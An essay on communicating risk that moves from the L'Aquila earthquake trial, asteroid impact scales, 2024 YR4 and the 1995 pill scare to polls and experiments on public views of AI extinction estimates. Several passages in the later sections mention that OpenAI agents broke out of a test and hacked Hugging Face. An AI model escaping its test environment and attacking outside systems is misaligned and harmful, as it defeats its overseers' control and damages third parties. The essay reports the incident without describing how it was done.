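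According to Eos, prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths, alleging that the seven had failed to assess the risk adequately and had falsely reassured the population. The prosecutors did not accuse them of failing to predict the earthquake, though people often describe the case that way. In 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison. Physics World reported that the judge blamed them for "conscious and uncritical" participation in a "media operation" ordered by the head of Civil Protection.

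In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not over the other 13, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and his conviction a year later. This left De Bernardinis, the official who had reassured the public on television, as the only person with a final conviction.

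### What forecasters publish now

After the earthquake, the Italian government asked an international commission, chaired by Jordan, how to use short-term forecasts. The commission distinguished a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or will not happen, from a forecast, which gives a probability. It found no reliable way to predict large earthquakes and recommended that Italy give the public forecasts instead. Jordan and colleagues also say officials shouldn't turn a forecast into a yes-or-no alarm, because when the probability is always low, a low alarm threshold produces many false alarms and a high one misses most earthquakes. People therefore learn less from the alarm than from the probability.

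The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting wanted the public to have open, regular and authoritative information about short-term earthquake probabilities, so that amateurs would not fill the gap. It said scientists should test their forecasting models continuously against new earthquakes. It also recommended that governments compare costs and benefits to decide in advance which probabilities should trigger which actions. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2009), a summary the commission released before its full report, adds that an independent panel of experts should interpret the forecasts and report directly to the head of Civil Protection.

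California already had fixed alert levels for the southern San Andreas fault, based on the chance of a major earthquake within three days:

| Level | Three-day probability | Experience up to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1% to 1% | Happens in most years, with no action |
| C | 1% to 5% | Bombay Beach swarms of 2001 and 2009 |
| B | 5% to 25% | Twice in nearly 20 years |
| A | Above 25% | Never |

Fixed levels did not guarantee consistent decisions. The state issued a formal advisory after the 2001 swarm but not after the 2009 swarm, even though the 2009 swarm had a stronger shock closer to the fault.

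Another earthquake swarm struck near Bombay Beach in September 2016. The US Geological Survey put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake on the southern San Andreas within seven days at between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 100, compared with about 1 in 6,000 in a normal week. Readers were given the raised risk, its uncertainty, the period it covered and the usual risk, none of which L'Aquila's residents had been given.

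The Survey's routine aftershock forecasts follow a similar pattern. They first advise people to be ready for more earthquakes, then give the chance of aftershocks above each of several magnitudes over the next day, week, month and year, with the likely number of smaller ones. They also explain that aftershocks become less frequent over time but that a large one can temporarily increase their number again, so readers know in advance that the estimate may rise.

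Short-term forecasts are still less useful than long-term ones. Italy's 2004 hazard map had already placed L'Aquila in one of the country's most dangerous zones. Strict building codes and reinforced old buildings protect people even when no one recognises the warning signs, and the commission considered them the most effective measures.

### Two scales for asteroids

Astronomers have something that earthquake forecasters lack, which is a way to calculate where a particular asteroid will be years from now. They use two scales to describe the risk of an impact. The Palermo scale, meant for specialists, compares the risk from one asteroid with the background risk from all others of at least the same energy. ESA's *Definitions & Assumptions*, a page from the European Space Agency, gives the formula:

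PS = log₁₀(P / (f × ΔT))

P is the probability of impact and ΔT is the number of years until the potential impact. The background frequency f, the expected number of equally powerful impacts per year, is about 0.03 × E^(−0.8), where E is the energy in megatons of TNT. A score of 0 means the asteroid's risk equals the background risk, 1 means ten times as much, and −1 means a tenth.

On 18 February 2025, ESA put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in December 2032, 7.84 years later, at 2.8%. The impact energy would be about 8 megatons, so f is 0.03 × 8^(−0.8), or 0.0057 a year. The expected number of impacts of at least that size before the date is 0.0057 × 7.84, or 0.045. The score is therefore log₁₀(0.028 / 0.045), or about −0.20, which matches the value in ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025). This means that an impact by 2024 YR4 was about 60% as likely as an impact by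 some other object of that size or larger over the same period.

The score depends on an uncertain background frequency. The formula implies one such impact about every 176 years, and the newsletter gives one every few centuries. But in January ESA (2025) had told the public that an asteroid of this size hits every few thousand years. At one impact every 2,000 years, the score would be about +0.85, or seven times the background risk. The probability of impact is the same whichever frequency is used, so readers need to see that probability as well as the score.

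Astronomers designed the Torino scale for the public. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. NASA describes level 3 as at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. It says the asteroid deserves attention from astronomers, and from the public and officials if the encounter is less than a decade away. It adds that new observations will most likely move the asteroid to level 0.

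An earlier version of the asteroid scale described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". Critics said this frightened people, so in 2005 astronomers announced new wording for each level without changing the calculations, according to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*. Those levels now merit "attention by astronomers", which most readers will take to mean that somebody else is dealing with the problem, whereas "concern" left them to guess what they should do.

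### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, records how NASA's estimate of the probability of an impact changed:

| Date | Chance of impact in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% |
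| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 28 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 20 February | Below 1% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

When the asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth reached 1%, its Torino rating rose to level 3, the highest for any asteroid in twenty years. NASA then notified other US agencies, and an international warning network notified the United Nations. The rules for these notifications had existed for years, so nobody had to debate whether 1% was high enough to justify them.

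The asteroid's path stayed the same while astronomers narrowed down a wide range of possible positions for 2032. Suppose they know only that it will cross a line 1.27 million kilometres long that passes through the Earth, and that every point on the line is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1% of the line and the chance of impact is 1%. New observations then rule out two-thirds of the line. The chance of impact rises to 3% if the Earth is in the remaining third and falls to zero otherwise.

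At the peak, ESA (2025) told readers that the rising probability was "an expected result" of learning more about the orbit. Small rises can be common, but a rarer fall to zero must balance them, because the possible revised estimates must average out to the present one (in the example, 1/3 × 3% + 2/3 × 0% = 1%). If each observation rules out only a tenth of the line, the estimate rises from 1% to about 1.1% nine times out of ten and drops to zero otherwise.

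So a rise is normal, but it is still bad news. When the estimate for 2024 YR4 reached 3.1%, people had reason to take the asteroid about three times as seriously as at 1%, though it still had a 96.9% chance of missing. About 60 asteroids have reached Torino level 1 since 1999 and later fallen to level 0, according to ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025). This doesn't show that astronomers exaggerate, because there was about a 94% chance that even the two asteroids with the highest probabilities, 2024 YR4 and the much larger Apophis, which reached 2.7% in 2004, would both miss.

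In January, when the estimate was 1.2%, ESA told the public that such probabilities often rise before dropping quickly to zero. It advised colleagues to be open about the known facts, avoid speculation, and point out that a 1% chance of impact is a 99% chance of a miss. NASA specialists used simulations of future observations to prepare the agency's leaders. On 22 January one specialist warned that the figure could reach 4% or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero".

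NASA also declined to publish a map of the places the asteroid might hit, because such a map leaves out the much larger region of space where the asteroid would miss the Earth. An amateur published a fairly accurate one anyway. A newspaper redrew it to include countries that were not on the original, and some smaller papers copied the mistake.

Borzych judged the communication a success because most coverage was accurate and not sensational. But this was NASA reviewing its own work, and accurate articles don't show that readers understood them. Hirabayashi (2025), an aerospace engineer, thought that a probability without context had guided the public poorly, and suggested waiting for more data or developing new measures. Waiting would also have been risky. The data were already public, so if officials had said nothing, other people would have explained the number, as happened in L'Aquila.

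In late February, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) still gave the asteroid a 1.7% chance of hitting the Moon. That estimate followed the same pattern. It rose to 4.3% by June, and then in February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again and its measurements ruled out a lunar impact. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) puts its closest distance to the Moon at about 22,900 kilometres and rules out any impact with the Earth in the next 100 years.

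### The pill warning of 1995

In October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that some newer contraceptive pills, known as third-generation pills, were about twice as likely as older ones to cause blood clots. A clot can kill if it reaches the lungs. The committee wrote to doctors, but many heard the news from the media first, and worried patients were already calling before the letter arrived.

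The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have often used the case to show why absolute risks matter. In the studies behind the warning, about 1 in 7,000 women taking the older pills had a clot each year, compared with about 2 in 7,000 taking the newer ones. The risk had doubled, but a woman on a newer pill still had a 99.97% chance of avoiding a clot that year.

Many women stopped taking the pill. Gigerenzer's group cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year, and about as many extra births. Pregnancy can also cause clots, and doctors at the time put that risk at about 4 in 7,000 pregnancies, twice the yearly risk on the newer pills.

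The 13,000 is nearly the whole increase in recorded abortions, from about 154,000 in 1995 to about 168,000 in 1996. The number had fallen every year since 1990, so the warning is a likely cause of the sudden reversal. But abortions continued to rise for years after the scare, which suggests other causes may have contributed too.

The committee was right to tell women about the difference in clot risk. If a million women had switched directly from newer to older pills, about 140 a year would have avoided a clot. The committee had also advised women not to stop taking the pill without speaking to a doctor. But "twice the risk" was easier to remember than that advice, and it didn't help women compare the risk of newer pills with that of older pills, other contraceptives or pregnancy.

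Later evidence confirmed the ratio better than the absolute numbers. In 2013 the European Medicines Agency put the yearly risk at 5 to 7 in 10,000 for women on common older pills and 9 to 12 in 10,000 for those on the newer pills in the 1995 warning. The newer pills still carried nearly twice the risk, but both risks were roughly four times the earlier estimates. A good warning in 1995 would have included both absolute risks and a note that they were less certain than the ratio between them.

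### What carries over to AI

People who warn about AI can copy the wording of the 2016 earthquake forecast, which put the raised risk next to the usual risk for the same period. But seismologists and astronomers base the usual risk on records of past events, whereas for AI both numbers come from judgement. This makes a Palermo scale for AI impractical. The biology experts' estimate of a 1.5% epidemic risk, raised by AI, would score 0.7 against their own baseline of 0.3%. The middle half of the later panel's estimates, for a slightly broader event, ran from 0.005% to 1%. With those as the background, the same 1.5% would score anywhere from 2.5 (300 times the usual risk) down to 0.2 (1.5 times).

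A system like the Torino scale is more promising because its descriptions specify who should pay attention. A rating such as "very low but not negligible" could become "regulators should review this model's safeguards, but users need not change anything". Developers' capability thresholds already link test results to safeguards in this way, although each company defines its own. Three centres independently calculated the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, and their peak estimates of 2.3%, 2.8% and 3.1% were close enough to support the same response. Estimates of extinction risk from AI differ by a factor of fifty or more. An AI scale would therefore also need an independent panel, as Italy's commission recommended for earthquakes, and a rule for what to do when the panel's members disagree.

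Astronomers could reassure people that more data would almost certainly bring the impact probability down to zero. Nobody can honestly promise this about AI, because a model released next month may be more dangerous than today's, and the estimate could stay at a few percent for decades. Stating in advance which findings would change an estimate can at least keep a revision from looking like panic or a cover-up.

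Waiting also had fewer drawbacks for the asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the space agencies' advisory group decided to delay planning a deflection mission, because better observations would arrive within about three months and the possible impact was nearly eight years away. With AI, as with earthquakes, decisive evidence might come too late to act on. Measures such as disease surveillance and screening of DNA orders would help protect against AI-related epidemics, as strong buildings do against earthquakes.

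Finally, officials who reject an overconfident prediction should avoid making their own. Someone who claims that AI will certainly kill everyone by 2030 has no better method than Giuliani had, but that doesn't mean the risk is normal or isn't rising.

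## How the public hears estimates of AI catastrophe

Space agencies could agree in advance on how to describe the risk from an asteroid, but estimates of AI catastrophe mostly reach people through news stories about researchers' online posts. Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios, and Hubinger's 10% estimate spread with it.

### What the September polls asked

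From 13 to 15 September 2026, the polling firm Public First asked people in the US, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany how great a risk AI poses of destroying humanity. Politico had commissioned the poll, which reached more than 2,000 people in each country. On average, 12% thought humanity's destruction almost certain, according to irtafax (2026). The American figure was 17%, so the other five countries averaged about 11%. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the top three American answers, and Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* adds the bottom two:

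| Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26% |
| Very small risk | 15% |
| No risk | 7% |

News reports usually added the top three answers and said that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. Adding only the top two gives 37%, and adding the top four gives 78% who see some risk. All three totals are correct but make very different headlines. The 63% depends on people who chose the middle answer, which is an easy choice for someone with no firm view.

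None of the answers is a number, so we can't tell how many people agree with Hubinger. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction could reasonably call that moderate or significant. "Almost certain" is easier to convert into a number. If the 17% who chose it meant a probability of at least 90%, the average American estimate would be at least 15% even if everyone else thought the risk was zero. That is close to the mean answers in the last two AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, 16.2% in 2023 and 18.3% in 2024. But some people in online polls click on an extreme answer without much thought, so this calculation is weak evidence.

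Other polls asked different questions and got very different results:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, US adults, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, US voters, May–June 2026 | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% said it was |
| YouGov, several Western countries, earlier | Which three causes of human extinction are most likely? | 9% to 16% included AI or robots |

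These results are compatible because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern, and a person can be very concerned about something they think has a 1% chance of happening. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll by the magazine The Argument, which asked what people thought likely, a much stricter standard. YouGov made people choose from a list, and 53% to 65% picked nuclear war. Someone could put AI fourth on that list and still be frightened of it. Older polls show a similar gap. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, which collects survey questions from many countries, gives 54% agreement for questions about concern over extinction from AI and 28% for questions about how people perceive the risk.

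The answer options matter just as much when pollsters ask what to do about AI. Public First offered a choice between pausing AI development, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it for its large benefits. Among Americans, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Many who chose Public First's pause would probably have preferred a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

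### Whether the September statements changed opinion

These polls cannot show that the statements by Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano caused the opinions they recorded. Public First began its poll five days after Coxon resigned, but other events before the poll could also have influenced respondents. OpenAI agents had broken out of a test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown.

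The earlier polls don't show whether fear of extinction has risen either. In the spring, 27% of voters told The Argument that extinction was likely, and in September, 37% of adults told Public First that the risk was significant or destruction almost certain. Opinion may have shifted, but the questions and the samples also differed. The one direct comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This suggests that broader attitudes were stable, but fear of extinction could have risen without changing people's answers about daily life.

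To measure the effect of the statements, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people the same question before and after 8 September. Even then, people who don't follow AI news would be hard to use as a comparison group, because they may differ in other ways from those who do.

### An hour at Harvard

Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the same people before and after a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues. Audience questions followed. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

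The median answer before the event was already in the 40% to 60% range, so most of the worry in the room predated the talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement.

After the event, the median answer was in the 60% to 80% range. Much of the apparent 20-point rise comes from the width of the ranges. Using the middle of each range, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* calculates that the mean rose by only six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. The ranges may also have pushed answers up, since five of the seven were above 20% and anyone who thought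 the risk was below 5% had only one option.

The event affected newcomers most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Their confidence in their answers also rose the most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered theirs. In the project by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned participants and sceptics argued for eight weeks and barely changed their estimates. People who are new to the subject seem to change their views more easily than people who have thought about it for years, so polls of the general public could change quickly.

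The study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. The study's two authors were also the speaker and the moderator.

### Extinction against nearer harms

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a message from the views of the people who choose to hear it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, with a total of 10,800 people. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as biased software. Participants saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, or headlines about its immediate harms to society or its benefits.

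The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more throughout. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

These experiments are good evidence about what individuals feel shortly after reading a headline, but weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about two risks at once, but a regulator with twenty inspectors has to choose which risks they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

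Campaigners want to know what gets people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw several sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. This method only compares the messages with each other, so the existential risk messages may have persuaded some people and still come last. The study also relied on people's own predictions of what would move them to sign a petition or contact a politician, which may be wrong.

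A real incident may be more persuasive than a warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script described the Hugging Face attack instead, and participants who might have dismissed catastrophe as scaremongering found it plausible. This result is promising but tentative, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and focus groups are small. The attack shows that AI agents can escape a test and do damage, but it doesn't establish whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 0.1%.

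None of these studies compared a warning that contains a probability with the same warning without one. Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly assigning people to read a statement that AI "could kill all humans", the same statement with "more than 10%" added, or a version that also calls the 10% a personal guess. They could then ask how likely people think extinction is, how sure they think the speaker is, and whether they would support a particular precaution at a stated cost. Until someone does this, claims about how a figure like 10% affects the public rest on indirect evidence.

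### Ten per cent as a safety statistic

Some people fear that the public will hear a 10% estimate of AI catastrophe as a measured failure rate and panic. Axios noted that inside an AI laboratory the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Campaigners do treat the figure as a failure rate. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that at a protest in Brussels in September, Didier Coeurnelle of PauseAI Belgium compared Hubinger's estimate to boarding a plane with a one in ten chance of exploding in mid-air.

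But the comparison still has some force for people who understand that the estimate is a guess. A passenger who learned that the airline's head of safety was only guessing at 10% would still refuse to board, at least until other engineers had given their own estimates.

The polls show a lot of alarm but little sign that Hubinger's 10% estimate caused it. Someone who took the 10% literally would not call humanity's destruction almost certain. The 17% of Americans who did must have had other reasons, or remembered the words "could kill all humans" and forgotten the number. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, sees the Public First results as an ordinary technology panic, in which people have heard frightening stories but felt few of the benefits. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. That may explain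 some of the fear, but not why researchers who use AI all day also give figures of 10%.

### Ten per cent as "probably not"

The opposite fear is that people will hear a 10% chance of extinction as a 90% chance that everything will be fine, and do nothing. The strongest sign of complacency is the gap between what people say they fear and what they treat as important. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. So only about 7% of those who thought extinction was likely did rank it, hardly more than the share among all voters.

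The voters had just said that extinction was likely, so this can't be because they heard a low number as "probably not". Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical to people until they notice AI affecting their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a disaster nobody has experienced, though they didn't examine either explanation in their message test. Some voters who called extinction likely may also not have really believed it, since their answer to a poll has no consequences for them.

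Online searches are closer to actual behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several well-publicised warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until August 2025, when news stories linked chatbots to suicides. The data end before the events of 2026.

The gap also depends on how pollsters measure importance. In June 2026 Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their main concerns for the next five years, and just over a third included AI development, according to GZERO Media (2026). People can also support a policy without making it a priority. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the first round of focus groups, participants backed specific safety rules whether or not they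 worried about catastrophe. Campaigners for such rules may therefore not need the public to accept any particular probability.

### Suspicion of motive

When someone at an AI company says that AI might kill everyone, listeners also have to decide why the person is saying it. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, as either a public-relations blunder or calculated fear marketing. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that such warnings can advertise how powerful the technology is.

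Most people don't seem to share this suspicion. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reports that in the Public First poll, about half of Americans thought the warnings from AI companies were sincere and 26% called them marketing. People in the other five countries also tended to think the warnings were sincere. Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to suspect marketing, which fits the conservatives' reaction in the focus groups. Yet 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible because someone can believe that a company's leaders are afraid and still not trust them to act on that fear.

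A warning is stronger evidence of sincere concern when people who believe in the danger are much more likely to give it than people who don't. Suppose a researcher who believes in the danger has a 20% chance of posting a warning, and one who doesn't has a 5% chance of posting the same warning for publicity. The post then multiplies the odds that its author is sincere by four. If both were equally likely to post, the odds would not change. A promise of sincerity does little to change the ratio, since someone seeking publicity would make the same promise. This limits what listeners can learn from the videos described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, in which current and former employees of AI companies say that their fears are not marketing. Resigning is better evidence, because someone who only wants publicity is less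 likely to give up a job for it.

Disclosure can help a listener make this judgement. A report that quotes an estimate should state who employs the speaker, whether they own shares in the company and who arranged the statement. For example, the videos were collected by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Reports should disclose the same facts about people who play down the danger. Digi24 quotes Max Junestrand, who said that much of the talk about AI hacking incidents was marketing, and identifies him as the head of an AI company worth more than $5 billion. The effect of such disclosures on trust is unknown because none of these polls or experiments tested it.

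A speaker's interests can also bias an estimate in either direction. An employee with valuable shares might exaggerate AI's power to impress investors, or understate its dangers to avoid regulation. Because even a sincere estimate may be wrong, a journalist reporting Hubinger's 10% can help readers more by adding an estimate from people with less at stake, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, than by speculating about his motives.
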